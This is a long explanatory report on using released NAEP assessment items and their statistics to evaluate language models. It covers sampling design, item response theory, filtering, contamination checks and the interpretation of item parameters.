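# National assessments such as NAEP as benchmarks for language models, and what their item statistics can support

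## What NAEP is and why it is used to test language models

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US federal survey of what schoolchildren know and can do in mathematics, reading and other subjects. It began in 1969, and its results appear as the Nation's Report Card. Many of its questions become public after use, along with statistics on how students answered them. Researchers have started giving these questions to large language models and comparing the models' answers with the students'. Some compare only the percentage correct, while others try to place a model on the ability scale that NAEP's statisticians built for students, which requires more statistical modeling and many more assumptions.

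The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), an agency of the US Department of Education, runs NAEP. The National Assessment Governing Board (2026), an independent 26-member body established by Congress, chooses the grades and subjects, determines the content and sets the achievement levels. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) describes the program's two branches. Main NAEP tests students in grades 4, 8 and 12 on current school content, while long-term trend NAEP tests children aged 9, 13 and 17 to track change over decades. Nearly all the work with language models draws on main NAEP, which covers mathematics and reading every two years in grades 4 and 8 and tests science, civics, US history and other subjects less often.

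According to NCES's *NAEP 2026 Facts for Teachers*, NAEP does not produce results for individual students, classrooms or schools. Only some of the students in a school take part, and NCES pools their answers with those from other schools to describe the nation, the states and some large urban districts. In 2024, 117,900 fourth-graders in 6,100 schools and 115,200 eighth-graders in 5,410 schools took the mathematics test, according to NCES's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment*. The grade 12 sample is smaller, with 19,300 students from 1,500 schools according to NCES's *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment*, and it has only national results. NCES deliberately oversamples schools with high concentrations of certain racial and ethnic groups and undersamples students from small schools, then weights the results to correct for this.

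NAEP reports results on scales from 0 to 500. In 2024, fourth-graders averaged 237 in mathematics, with a tenth of students scoring below 191 and a tenth above 280. Yee and Cramer warn that scores do not have the same meaning across grades or subjects. A 240 in fourth-grade mathematics therefore cannot be compared with a 240 in eighth-grade reading, whether the scores belong to a state or a language model.

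### Why each student sees only part of the test

A full assessment of eighth-grade mathematics, for example, needs far more questions than a child can answer in one sitting, so NAEP divides the questions into blocks and gives each student a couple of them. NCES's *New and Common Blocks for the 2022 Mathematics Assessment* shows 14 blocks per grade. In 2017, each student took two blocks of 15 questions, according to *About NAEP* from Teachers College, Columbia University. If the 2022 blocks were about that long, a student answered about 30 of roughly 200 questions.

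NAEP pairs blocks using a balanced incomplete block (BIB) design. NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* shows a small version with five blocks, A to E, and ten test booklets of two blocks each (AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, BD, CE, DA and EB). Every pair of blocks appears in exactly one booklet. Each block comes first in two booklets and second in two others, so no block is always taken last, when students are tired. Each booklet goes to one of ten equivalent groups of students, so four-tenths of the sample takes any given block and one-tenth takes any given pair. With 14 blocks, covering every pair would require 91 booklets, and NCES allows for a looser version in *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design*, in which some pairs appear more often than others.

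NAEP's design collects many answers to each question but few from each student. If 117,900 students each take two of 14 blocks, every question gets about 17,000 answers. Because each block goes to a representative sample, as the American Institutes for Research's *BIB Spiraling* points out, the share of students who answered a question correctly can serve as a national figure without further modeling. But each student sees only a small part of the pool, in a single subject. A researcher who gives a model both the mathematics and the reading questions therefore gets a profile across subjects that NAEP does not have for any student.

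The missing answers make it hard to compare students. Suppose one student gets 22 of 30 questions right on two easy blocks and another gets 18 of 30 right on two hard ones. The first student has the higher raw count, but the second may well be better at math. Averaging over thousands of students does not fully solve this, because NCES wants to report the spread of achievement as well as its average, and counts from different booklets are not on the same scale.

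### Item response theory as a picture

NCES uses item response theory (IRT) to get round this. An item is a single question together with its scoring rule. IRT gives each item a curve on a graph, with ability along the bottom and the chance of a correct answer up the side. The curve is low and nearly flat for weak students, climbs somewhere in the middle, and levels off close to certainty for strong students. The harder the item, the more ability a student needs for a good chance of answering correctly, so the climb comes farther to the right. If the item is multiple choice with four options, the curve starts at about 25 percent, because a student who knows nothing still guesses right about that often.

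Ability can't be observed directly, so statisticians estimate it from a large table of right and wrong answers with many gaps. They look for the set of curves and the spread of abilities that would make that table most likely. Because the booklets overlap, every item can be placed on one scale. Answers from students who took blocks A and B show how hard A is relative to B, and answers from students who took B and C link those two. Once the curves are estimated, a student's pattern of answers indicates a region of the ability scale, whichever blocks that student took. NCES's *Estimation of NAEP Score Scales* explains that IRT is used to put students who received different blocks on a common scale.

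Only 30 answers are too few to estimate a student's ability precisely, so NCES computes group results from random draws called plausible values, never from individual scores. A few numbers called item parameters determine the shape of each item's response curve, and NCES publishes them for many items.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) explains that item parameters in this system remain comparable even when not every person answered every item. AI researchers find this property especially attractive because a model that has answered only the published questions could, in principle, be placed on the students' scale. However, the curves are based on children's answers. They describe how the chance of success rises with ability among American students in a given grade, and the theory does not guarantee that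 a language model's successes and failures follow the same curves.

### What evaluators get from a public test

Many AI benchmarks are lists of questions with an answer key, often with little information about how hard the questions are or how people would do on them. For NAEP items, NCES's *Cognitive Items and Instruments* documents the development process. The Governing Board supplies a framework for the subject, specialists write items to fit it, and outside experts revise both the items and their scoring guides. Editors check for fairness. NCES then tries the items on students in many of the states due to take part in the next assessment and uses the results to select items. Before an item counts, there have been several chances to remove it if it confuses good students for some accidental reason.

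In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 631 multiple-choice mathematics items from NAEP, citing its rigorous development process and its status as the only continuing assessment with a nationally representative sample of American students. They had two measures of each item's difficulty, NAEP's own label (easy, medium or hard) and the percentage of students who answered correctly. They confirmed that the two agree, since items labelled "easy" had higher success rates in every grade.

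NAEP's main attraction is probably that it lets researchers compare models with students. An AI company could recruit its own sample of, say, 50 eighth-graders, but this would be slow, and the results would be a poor guide to how students perform nationally. NAEP's figures are based on thousands of answers per item, and for multiple-choice items they include the share of students who picked each wrong option. The data are free in the NAEP Questions Tool, an online collection that NCES built mainly for teachers, where most items come with a scoring guide, sample student responses and performance data.

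Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, add that NAEP is a continuing program, so a dataset can grow as new items come out. New items matter more for testing models than for testing children, because published questions can end up in the next model's training data. Free access makes the items convenient to use but also creates this risk. Careful item writing cannot settle how far the advantages of a good school test carry over to models.

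### Three uses that need different evidence

Studies with NAEP items pursue at least three aims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The simplest aim is to measure what a model can do, and for this student performance hardly matters. A claim that a model can handle eighth-grade mathematics requires evidence that the questions cover that subject, that the model did not see them in training, and that its right answers come from the skill in question. Even then, the claim should be worded cautiously. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), which treats AI benchmarks as a form of educational measurement, makes claims only about observed performance, not underlying competence. The items may also be too easy to separate strong models. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, correctly answered 93 percent of the 631 items that Acquaye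 and colleagues collected. A test on which a small model does that well can establish a minimum level of performance, but it does little to distinguish stronger models.

Srivatsa and colleagues gave 489 mathematics and reading items to 11 models and used IRT to express each model's ability as a percentile among students, with the average student at the 50th. Strong general-purpose models scored above the average student in every grade. Such a percentile is a sound comparison only if the items work the same way for models as for students, a condition that testing specialists call measurement invariance. If a model correctly does long calculations that most children get wrong but fails a question about a clock face, its total reflects a different mixture of skills from a student's identical total. The score might still be useful as a summary of how many questions the model got right, but "better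 than 80 percent of eighth-graders" would describe it only loosely.

The third use is to simulate students. Test developers spend a lot of money trying out new questions on children, and they would like a model that can stand in for the children. Such a model has to make the mistakes that students make, on the questions that students find hard, so a model that answers every question correctly is unsuitable.

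Acquaye and colleagues simulated classrooms by asking models to play students at four skill levels, from below basic to advanced, and compared each classroom's success rate on each item with the national rate. Their best correlations were 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12 (1 would be a perfect match). Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 models on 549 items in reading, history and economics. They assigned no roles and measured the probability each model gave to the right answer. The correlations with students' results were generally weak, and on some fourth-grade history items, certain models gave the right answer a higher probability when students found the question harder. The two studies differ in subject and method, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that success at simulation depends heavily on how researchers set it up.

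Models that answer test items more accurately do not always simulate students better. In Acquaye and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-9B got 72 percent of the items right when it answered as itself, and its simulated classrooms correlated with real students at between 0.61 and 0.74, depending on the grade. Qwen3-4B got 93 percent right, but its correlations were 0.58 to 0.62. The researchers conclude that mathematically weaker models make better simulated students. That seems too simple, because Llama-3-8B got 81 percent right, between the other two, and had much lower correlations than either, at 0.42 to 0.44. Something about the Gemma models other than weakness in math may explain their results. Even so, a high score on NAEP items is not a good reason to choose a model for simulating students.

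A phrase like "the model performs at an eighth-grade level" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three claims is meant. A model may match the eighth-grade average by getting easy questions wrong and hard ones right. Srivatsa and colleagues found that some weaker models happened to perform close to the average student. When they told models to answer as an average student of a given grade, no combination of model and prompt matched students across both subjects and all grades.

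### The supply of questions and statistics in 2026

The newest main NAEP results are from the 2024 assessment. NCES released the mathematics and reading results for grades 4 and 8 in January 2025. The results for eighth-grade science and twelfth-grade mathematics and reading followed on September 9, 2025, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *Q&A with Lesley Muldoon*, an interview with the Governing Board's executive director. The latest release of any kind, NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), came out on June 10, 2026, and covers the long-term trend tests, which are of limited help to evaluators. As Carrillo (2026) notes in *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*, those tests have used many of the same questions since the 1970s, and NCES cannot publish questions it plans to reuse.

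The same constraint applies to main NAEP, but less strictly. All 14 mathematics blocks in the 2022 assessment came from 2019, with no new ones in either grade. Repeating blocks helps NCES measure change, but it also slows the release of new items to the public.

The 2026 assessment ran from January 26 to March 20, with an expected 600,000 students. Soldner and Muldoon (2026), in *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card*, describe it as the first under new frameworks for mathematics and reading. The mathematics test has more scenario-based tasks, and the reading test now measures comprehension of science and social studies texts specifically. Results in both subjects are due in early 2027, later than usual, because NCES first has to check that changes in scores do not simply reflect the new devices and frameworks. Until then, studies of language models can use only items and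 student results from the older frameworks. The added scenario-based tasks may also leave fewer usable items for researchers who, like Srivatsa and colleagues, keep only text-only questions.

Staff shortages could also delay the release of old questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NCES shrank from 104 staff to 12 between January 2025 and January 2026. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, dated December 1, 2026, also reports that NCES's parent institute began rebuilding in September 2025 after finding that it lacked certain skills, and that it still has no workforce plan. Soldner and Muldoon mention six new staff on the NAEP team. The 2026 testing still finished on its planned date, and scoring was nearly complete by May, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing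 Board Meeting* (2026). But preparing old questions for publication is less urgent than releasing results, so a short-staffed agency might well postpone it. The Board's *Assessment Schedule* (2026) lists mathematics and reading again in 2028, 2030 and 2032, so evaluators can expect new student results about every two years, but new questions only as fast as NCES retires old blocks.

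## Collecting the released questions

Researchers take their items from the NAEP Questions Tool, which held 1,397 questions in October 2004, according to NCES. By January 2017 it held more than 3,000, according to the NAEP website. An undated South Carolina Department of Education page, *Tools and Applications*, gives the same figure. NCES adds dozens of questions after each assessment.

The tool provides the key or scoring guide, sample answers and, for most questions, state and national results, according to NCES's user guide, *NAEP Questions Tool*. Users can filter the questions by difficulty label and content area. Some questions also come with the IRT parameters that Säuberli and colleagues used.

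Each item's identifier is worth saving along with its text, because identifiers let readers tell how many questions two studies share. *Can generative AI and ChatGPT outperform humans on cognitive-demanding problem-solving tasks* (Zhai, Nyaaba and Ma, 2024) gives the identifier 2019-4S8 #14 for a question about the pitch of a plucked rubber band. The identifier encodes the year, the grade, the subject and block, and the item's place in the block.

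The collection is small because NCES keeps most questions secret for reuse. It releases about a quarter of the questions on each assessment, according to the Alaska Department of Education's *Public Access to Questions*. Under the US Code's *National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2020), the Commissioner for Education Statistics may withhold a question for up to ten years after its first use, or longer if needed for the long-term trend tests. Members of the public can ask to see secret questions in a secure setting but cannot take copies away. An unauthorized person who knowingly discloses, publishes or uses such questions can face a fine or a felony charge. Pasting one into a commercial chatbot would probably count as disclosure, so outside researchers can't build a private test set from secret questions.

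### What the filters remove

Most studies of language models want questions that they can present as text and grade automatically. Each requirement costs items.

Images are the most obvious problem. Srivatsa and colleagues dropped every question with a diagram, a table or multimedia, so that difficulty with vision would not be mistaken for difficulty with language. Säuberli and colleagues replaced images with their alternative text, the written description attached to an image for people who can't see it, and then manually removed the questions that required the full image. This keeps more questions but can change the task. A student reading a bar chart must find the right bar and read its value off the axis. If the description states the value, the model skips that step, and the students' percentage correct comes from a harder question than the one the model answered.

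Written answers are difficult to grade at scale. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that a few sample answers can't cover everything a grader should accept, and that reliable scoring often takes an expert. The usual filter drops these questions, which also makes a test easier. Zhai and colleagues kept them, and their list gives difficulty labels for 50 science tasks. Of the 13 written-answer tasks, 10 are hard and 3 are medium, while only 9 of the 33 multiple-choice tasks are hard. Keeping only multiple choice would have cut the share of hard tasks from 38 to 27 percent. Students can guess at multiple choice, which probably accounts for some of the difference in difficulty.

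Copyright affects reading tests in particular. NCES can't always republish a passage that it licensed for the assessment, and Säuberli and colleagues excluded reading items whose full passage was missing. Several questions usually depend on one passage, so a single licensing problem can remove them all. The losses may not be random, because commercially published stories seem more likely to be missing than old texts in the public domain. It would be sensible to compare the shares of literary and informational passages before and after these exclusions.

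Four studies produced the following sets:

| Study | Items | Subjects | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivatsa and colleagues | 489 | 249 mathematics, 240 reading | Multiple choice, text only |
| Säuberli and colleagues | 549 | 252 reading, 204 US history, 93 economics | Multiple choice with four options; descriptions in place of images |
| Acquaye and colleagues | 631 | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
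| Zhai and colleagues | 54 | Science | All formats released from 2019; 47 left after removing items that needed images or simulations |

Srivatsa and colleagues kept 82 mathematics items in grade 4, 106 in grade 8 and 61 in grade 12, while Acquaye and colleagues kept 228, 282 and 121. Diagrams can't explain the whole difference. Qwen3-4B got its 93 percent on the larger set from text alone, so most of those items must be answerable from their words (or the model had seen them before, a possibility taken up below). Acquaye and colleagues mention no rule for images, so anyone reusing their set should check for questions that refer to a missing figure.

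### Comparing the mix before and after filtering

NAEP's framework sets a target share of the test for each content area. NCES's *Distribution of Mathematics Questions* lists the 2024 eighth-grade targets as 30 percent algebra, 20 percent each for number and geometry, and 15 percent each for measurement and data analysis. The actual shares were within three percentage points of every target. A filtered set of questions is not held to these targets. A text-only rule should remove the largest shares of questions from geometry and data analysis, since those questions so often ask students to read a figure or a graph.

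NCES warned in 2004 that the released questions do not fully cover an assessment's content, skills or range of difficulty. But according to NCES's figures for 2024 mathematics, the content mix of the released questions is close to that of the full test, so most of the distortion in a research set probably comes from the researchers' own filters. Acquaye and colleagues report percentages by content area that imply how many items each area had, and the table below compares their set with the 2024 figures.

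| Content area (% of items) | Grade 4, full test | Grade 4, released | Grade 4, 631-item set | Grade 8, full test | Grade 8, released | Grade 8, 631-item set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 41 | 44 | 23 | 19 | 30 |
| Measurement | 17 | 22 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Geometry | 15 | 16 | 8 | 17 | 19 | 16 |
| Data analysis | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Algebra | 16 | 13 | 13 | 28 | 31 | 26 |

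In grade 4, geometry's share of the released set is almost 50 percent smaller than its share of the test. In grade 8, geometry's share is only slightly smaller, but data analysis's share is smaller by a quarter. The set matches the test less closely in grade 12, where number makes up 25 percent of the set but 13 percent of the test, and data analysis makes up 16 percent of the set but 24 percent of the test. The comparison is rough because the 631 items come from many years and NAEP changed its grade 12 framework in 2005. A stricter check would compare each item with the test's mix of content areas in the year students took it.

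One measure of the drift is the share of items that would have to move to another area for the filtered set to match the full test's mix. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences |p − q| over all areas, where p is an area's share of the full test and q is its share of the filtered set. For the 631-item set, it is about 11 percent in grade 4, 8 percent in grade 8 and 12 percent in grade 12. For the 2024 released questions, it is about 7, 5 and 4 percent.

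Reweighting corrects some of this. A researcher computes the model's accuracy in each area, then averages these figures using the full test's shares as weights. Suppose a model gets 95 percent right everywhere except in fourth-grade geometry, where it gets 60. Its raw score on the 631-item set would be about 92 percent, and its reweighted score about 90. But the geometry figure would depend on just 19 items, and reweighting can't restore the geometry questions that need a diagram. If the model is weak at those questions, the reweighted score is still too high.

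Difficulty needs the same check. The 631 items consist of 254 easy, 217 medium and 160 hard ones, so about a quarter are hard. The Questions Tool's search panel shows the number of matching questions in parentheses beside each option. A researcher can therefore record the counts by difficulty, format and content area before filtering and compare them with the final set. This comparison takes a few minutes and no special access, but it shows only how the filters changed the released pool.

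Even a set that matches on all five content areas can miss narrower topics. *An NLP Crosswalk Between the Common Core State Standards and NAEP* (Camilli, 2024) uses the specifications for the 2026 fourth-grade mathematics test, which divide the five areas into 49 narrower descriptions of what items should measure, seven of them about fractions. The 82 fourth-grade mathematics items of Srivatsa and colleagues would average fewer than two per description, and quite possibly some descriptions would have none.

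Sorting items this finely by hand is slow, but software can shorten the work. Camilli describes a study by Butterfuss and Doran that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to match state science standards with NAEP's content statements. The closest match was the experts' choice only about 55 percent of the time, but the five closest matches included that choice about 95 percent of the time. A program could likewise suggest five specifications for each test item and let a person choose.

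### Contamination

The web text used to train a language model may include NAEP questions and their answers. An NCES brochure archived in 2008 advertised more than 2,000 released questions, some dating from 1990. The question bank Problem-Attic also has copies, with 1,252 questions in *NAEP Science* and 477 in *NAEP ELA*, and neither collection requires a subscription. Excluding NCES's website from a training set would therefore not keep the questions out.

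Researchers have made the problem worse by sharing their data. Acquaye and colleagues and Srivatsa and colleagues both put their question sets online. Each record in the Srivatsa set holds the question, the options, the correct answer and the percentage of students who chose each option. Sharing data is good scientific practice, but records in this format are also very convenient for training a model.

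The harm depends on what the model learned. Memorizing the answer key makes a model look more capable than it is, while memorizing student percentages would make it look better at predicting which questions students find hard. If the model has seen only the question, the effect is probably smaller, though familiar wording may still help.

Srivatsa and colleagues and Säuberli and colleagues do not list training-data contamination among their limitations. Acquaye and colleagues accept that the items may be in the training data but argue that their results stand, because a simulation does not test whether a model can find the answer. They also asked models directly what percentage of students would get each question right. The correlations with the true figures were close to zero, between −0.14 and 0.14 for ten open models and no more than 0.15 for GPT-4o.

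This is fairly good evidence that those models had not memorized the student statistics, but not that they hadn't memorized the answer keys, which are far more widespread. A memorized key could also spoil a simulation, since the model may give the correct answer even when playing a weak student. Acquaye and colleagues give a suggestive example from Llama-3-8B. Asked which expression does not equal 2 × 5 × 8, the model, playing a student below the basic level, argued for "two times forty" and then chose the correct option, ten times sixteen. They take this as a sign that the model puts accuracy ahead of its role. Recall of the key or a lucky slip could produce the same response, and a single item can't distinguish between these explanations.

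They also argue that a model is unlikely to have seen the student statistics and question text together, since NCES stores them separately. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the user guide explains how to create one document with questions, answers, student responses and performance data, and the published research sets now also combine them. For models trained after 2025, repeating the direct question would be safer than relying on the earlier result.

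The weaker models seem unlikely to have memorized the released questions wholesale. Gemma-3-4B got only 56 percent of the 631 items right, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. For a model that gets 93 percent right, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it worked out the answers or remembered them.

### Tests for contamination

One test of whether a model has seen an item is to show it the first part and ask it to continue word for word. The wrong options are the best part to withhold, because a model can work out the right answer but cannot calculate which wrong ones the item writer picked. Some items are still useless for this test. One fourth-grade question asks how many more weeks a girl must save for a flute, and its options are 9, 10, 11 and 12 weeks. A model that computes 9 could easily guess the rest. An eighth-grade question about a rise in an average has the options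 2, 3, 6, 12 and 20, and reproducing that list in order would be hard to explain unless the model had seen the item. The researcher should run the same test on newly written items in NAEP's style to see how often a model reproduces the wording by chance.

A model that fails to complete an item may still have been trained on it. It may have learned which answer goes with the question without being able to recite the text, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce documents. Reading passages can cause the opposite error, because a model may be able to recite a famous story without having been trained on NAEP's questions about it.

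Comparing a model's accuracy on items released before and after its training cutoff can test for contamination without asking the model to recite them. If the model does better on the earlier items, exposure is a likely reason, provided the two groups are equally hard. Student results allow a correction for differences in difficulty. A researcher can fit the logistic regression log-odds(correct) = α + βd + γr to the model's answers, where d is the item's difficulty for students and r is 1 if NCES released the item before the cutoff and 0 otherwise. A clearly positive γ suggests contamination.

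The main weakness is a lack of new items. Suppose a model gets about 90 percent right and there are 200 old items but only 20 new ones after filtering. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points between the two sets, so the test would detect only gross memorization. Dates can also mislead, because an item's date is the year students took it, and NCES may have kept it secret for years afterward. Developers do not always disclose exactly when a model's training data end. A model with web access can look up the answer whatever the date, so web search should be off during any of these tests.

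Researchers can also change the items. In the flute question, the girl has saved $20 a week for three weeks toward a price of $240, so she needs nine more weeks. If the price rises to $260, she needs ten. The answer options should change too. Someone who forgets the money already saved would answer 12 weeks in the original and 13 at the new price. A good altered version would offer 9, 10, 11 and 13 weeks, with 13 included for that mistake and 9 to help detect a model that is repeating the original answer from memory.

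Each item then serves as its own control, and only the items whose result changes count as evidence. If a model gets 20 items right only in the original version and 6 only in the altered one, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries. Harder arithmetic could also produce it, so the new numbers should be no harder to work with than the old ones. Most history and reading questions have no numbers to change, which leaves rewording them or shuffling the options. Säuberli and colleagues rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, to cancel a model's preference for certain letters. This also protects against a model that has memorized the correct letter. Neither rotation nor rewording helps if the model remembers the content of the right answer. Altered items also have no student statistics, so they can expose contamination but can't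 replace the originals in a comparison with students.

The questions that a text-only filter removes can still help show whether a model has seen the test before. If a question can't be answered without its diagram, a model given only the text should do no better than guessing. A score well above chance on such questions suggests that the model has seen them, or that the options give the answers away. Testing people on the same questions without the diagrams can help rule out the second explanation.

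None of the four studies describes running any of these tests on its items, so their capability scores are best read as upper limits. The release after the 2026 assessment will allow a cleaner check, at least for open models, because researchers can download the weights before NCES publishes the new questions. A model saved by then can't have learned them from the public release.

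## Reading the published item statistics

Researchers can look up percent correct and IRT parameters for many NAEP items. Percent correct is easy to read but applies only to the group that took the test. The parameters contain more information, but NCES publishes them in units that differ by grade, year and part of the subject. A researcher who overlooks this will get wrong results.

### Percent correct

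NCES's *Dichotomously Scored Items* defines percent correct as the number of correct responses divided by the total number of correct, wrong and omitted responses. A student omits an item by skipping it and then answering a later one in the same block. Items after the student's last answer count as not reached, and NCES leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose 19,000 students receive an item near the end of a block, and 9,000 answer correctly, 6,000 answer wrongly, 1,000 omit it and 3,000 do not reach it. Percent correct is 9,000 out of 16,000, or 56 percent, though only 47 percent of the students who received the item answered it correctly.

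The choice of denominator matters most in blocks where many students run out of time. NCES reports that in the 2019 grade 8 reading test, 24 percent of students left the last item of block R4 blank, compared with 3 percent in block R3. Many of them had probably run out of time, so percent correct for late items is skewed toward students who work quickly.

NCES's *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP* explains that the IRT analysis counts a skipped multiple-choice item with four options as a quarter of a correct answer, on the assumption that students skip only when they could do no better than guess. In percent correct, the same blank counts as wrong.

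Sampling error is small. About 19,000 students received each grade 8 reading block in 2019, so the standard error would be below half a percentage point in a simple random sample. The true error is somewhat larger because many of the students come from the same schools.

Percent correct depends on who was in the sample as well as on the item. Adding more students who struggle with reading would lower an item's percent correct even if its wording and every student's ability stayed the same. Since 2001, NCES has reported only on samples that include students with disabilities and English learners who need accommodations. For the 2000 reading test, it lists separate parameter tables for samples with and without accommodations.

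Comparing averages across tests is harder still. NCES's *Summary Item Response Rates, Reading Combined National and State Assessment* reports that in 2022, fourth-graders answered an average of 59 percent of multiple-choice reading items correctly and eighth-graders 68 percent. The eighth-graders mostly faced harder texts and questions, so the nine-point gap understates how much better they read. The fourth-grade average had been about one point higher in 2019, but that test had 74 multiple-choice items and the 2022 test had 68, so we can't tell from the averages alone whether the drop came from a change in the students or in the questions.

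### The three-parameter formula

IRT tries to separate the two. For multiple-choice items, NAEP uses the three-parameter logistic model, which NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* sets out as:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a student answers the item correctly, and θ (theta) is the student's ability. The other letters are the item's parameters.

The difficulty, b, is the ability θ at which the chance of success is halfway between the curve's floor, c, and 1. That chance is (1 + c)/2, which is more than 50 percent whenever students can guess.

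The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises; at θ = b, the slope is 1.7a(1 − c)/4. An item with a high a separates students just below b from those just above it but does little to distinguish students far from b from one another. According to NCES's *NAEP Assessment IRT Parameters*, a typically lies between 0 and 2 and b between −3 and 3.

The floor of the curve, c, is the chance that a very weak student picks the right option. People often call it the guessing parameter, but it need not equal one divided by the number of options. Weak students may choose a tempting wrong answer, which lowers c, or rule out implausible ones, which raises it. Item R058801, which appears in both the grade 4 and grade 8 reading tests, has a c of about 0.5 in each.

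Early IRT models used the cumulative normal curve, which is awkward to compute. The logistic curve has nearly the same shape, and scaling it by 1.7 keeps the two within about one percentage point of each other everywhere, so a has the same meaning as in the earlier models. Some IRT software leaves out the 1.7, which causes mistakes when researchers don't first multiply NAEP's a by it.

Item R080002, from the grade 8 reading test of 2019, has a = 1.11, b = 0.66 and c = 0.22, according to NCES. For a student at θ = 0, who is about average, the calculation goes as follows:

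- 1.7 × 1.11 × (0 − 0.66) = −1.245
- 1 / (1 + exp(1.245)) = 0.224
- P = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.224 = 0.39

Leaving out the 1.7 would give 0.47, which is too high. For strong students, leaving it out gives a figure that is too low. At θ = 2, for example, it gives 0.86 instead of the correct 0.94.

The table below repeats the calculation at five ability levels and adds two other items from the same block. R080008 is also multiple choice, with a = 0.67, b = 2.18 and c = 0.34. R080007 requires a short written answer.

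| Ability (θ) | R080002, % correct | R080008, % correct | R080007, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 23 | 35 | 4 |
| −1 | 25 | 36 | 11 |
| 0 | 39 | 39 | 28 |
| 1 | 73 | 48 | 56 |
| 2 | 94 | 64 | 81 |

R080008 has a much higher difficulty parameter (b) than R080002, but an average student has the same chance of answering either correctly, and a weak student is more likely to get R080008 right. This is because R080008 has a higher floor and a flatter curve, so it is hard mainly for good readers. Ranking items by b alone can therefore give a different order from ranking them by percent correct. Both rankings are valid, but a study of whether the same questions are hard for models and students should report which one it used.

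### Getting percent correct from the curve

Percent correct is the average height of an item's curve over all the students who took it. If abilities follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, a good approximation is:

percent correct ≈ c + (1 − c) × Φ(a(μ − b) / √(1 + a²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For R080002 with μ = 0, the formula gives 46 percent. This is higher than an average student's 39 percent chance because the floor limits how far weak students can fall below 39 percent, while strong students rise much further above it. For R080008, the formula gives 41 percent. The two items' difficulties are 1.5 units apart, but their percent correct differs by only five points.

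The formula also shows how much percent correct depends on the sample. If the average student were half a standard deviation better, percent correct on R080002 would rise from 46 to 57, even though a, b and c would stay the same.

Applying the same averaging to all ten items in block R4, with partial credit for longer answers, gives 48 percent of the available credit. NCES reports 49 percent. Anyone who downloads NAEP parameters can run this check, which would reveal a missing factor of 1.7 or items paired with the wrong parameters before the mistake affects any result about a model.

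### Written answers

NAEP uses the two-parameter logistic model for short written answers that graders mark right or wrong. NCES's *The Two-Parameter Logistic Model* gives the three-parameter formula with c fixed at zero, since a student who knows nothing is unlikely to write a correct answer by luck. A student at θ = b then has exactly a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Item R080007 has a = 0.69 and b = 0.79. Its b is close to that of R080002, but a student at θ = −2 has a 4 percent chance of answering it correctly, compared with 23 percent for R080002.

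NAEP uses the generalized partial credit model for longer answers, which can earn partial credit. The model has a, b and a set of d parameters, one for each step up in score. The odds of scoring i instead of i − 1 are exp(1.7a(θ − b + dᵢ)), which is equivalent to the form in NCES's *The Generalized Partial Credit Model*. The two scores are equally likely at θ = b − dᵢ. The d values for an item add up to zero, so b remains the item's overall location.

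Item R080010 has three possible scores, with a = 0.76, b = 0.47 and d values of 0.76 and −0.76. A score of 1 becomes more likely than 0 at θ = −0.29, and a score of 2 becomes more likely than 1 at θ = 1.23. An average student has a 36 percent chance of no credit, a 53 percent chance of partial credit and an 11 percent chance of full credit. For an item with only two possible scores, the model reduces to the two-parameter model.

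On some items, few students get the middle score. In the 2022 grade 4 test, the d values for item R087904 are in reverse order (−1.759 and 1.759). At θ = b, only about 12 percent of students would get partial credit, and the rest would split evenly between no credit and full credit. Treating a score of 1 on that item as "halfway there" would misdescribe how students answered it.

### Why the parameters have no fixed unit

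Estimating the parameters from students' answers is called calibration. As NCES describes it, the software begins with an assumed spread of abilities and finds the parameters that fit it. It then uses those parameters to improve the estimate of the spread and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Students' answers cannot determine where zero lies on the θ scale or how large a unit is. Replacing every θ with Aθ + B, every b with Ab + B and every a with a/A leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so every predicted chance of success stays the same. NCES therefore has to choose both, and in most cases it gives the students in the calibration a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, a b of 0.66 is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average student in the calibration.

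NCES calibrates items separately for each grade and, in reading, for each of two subscales, literary texts and informational texts. It makes new estimates for each assessment, using data from the current test and usually the previous one. A b of 0.5 therefore represents a different difficulty in grade 4 than in grade 8.

NCES converts θ to the 0–500 reporting scale with the formula score = Aθ + B. A was close to 50 and B close to 250 when NCES first created the reading and mathematics scales, but both have varied since. For grade 8 informational reading in 2019, NCES's *Coefficients of Linear Transformation of the Subscales from the Calibrating Scale Units* lists A = 38.55 and B = 266.57. Item R080002's b of 0.66 therefore converts to 38.55 × 0.66 + 266.57, or about 292.

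NCES finds each new pair of constants, A and B, using students from the previous assessment, whose results are already on the reporting scale. It estimates their abilities again with the new parameters, then chooses A and B so that the old and new results agree. NCES's *Comparisons of Means and Percentiles of Scores and Transformed Provisional Scores* shows how well this worked for grade 4 reading in 2022. On the informational subscale, the means matched, and the five percentiles compared were all within 0.8 points. The link between years is therefore good for students as a group, although a single item can still drift.

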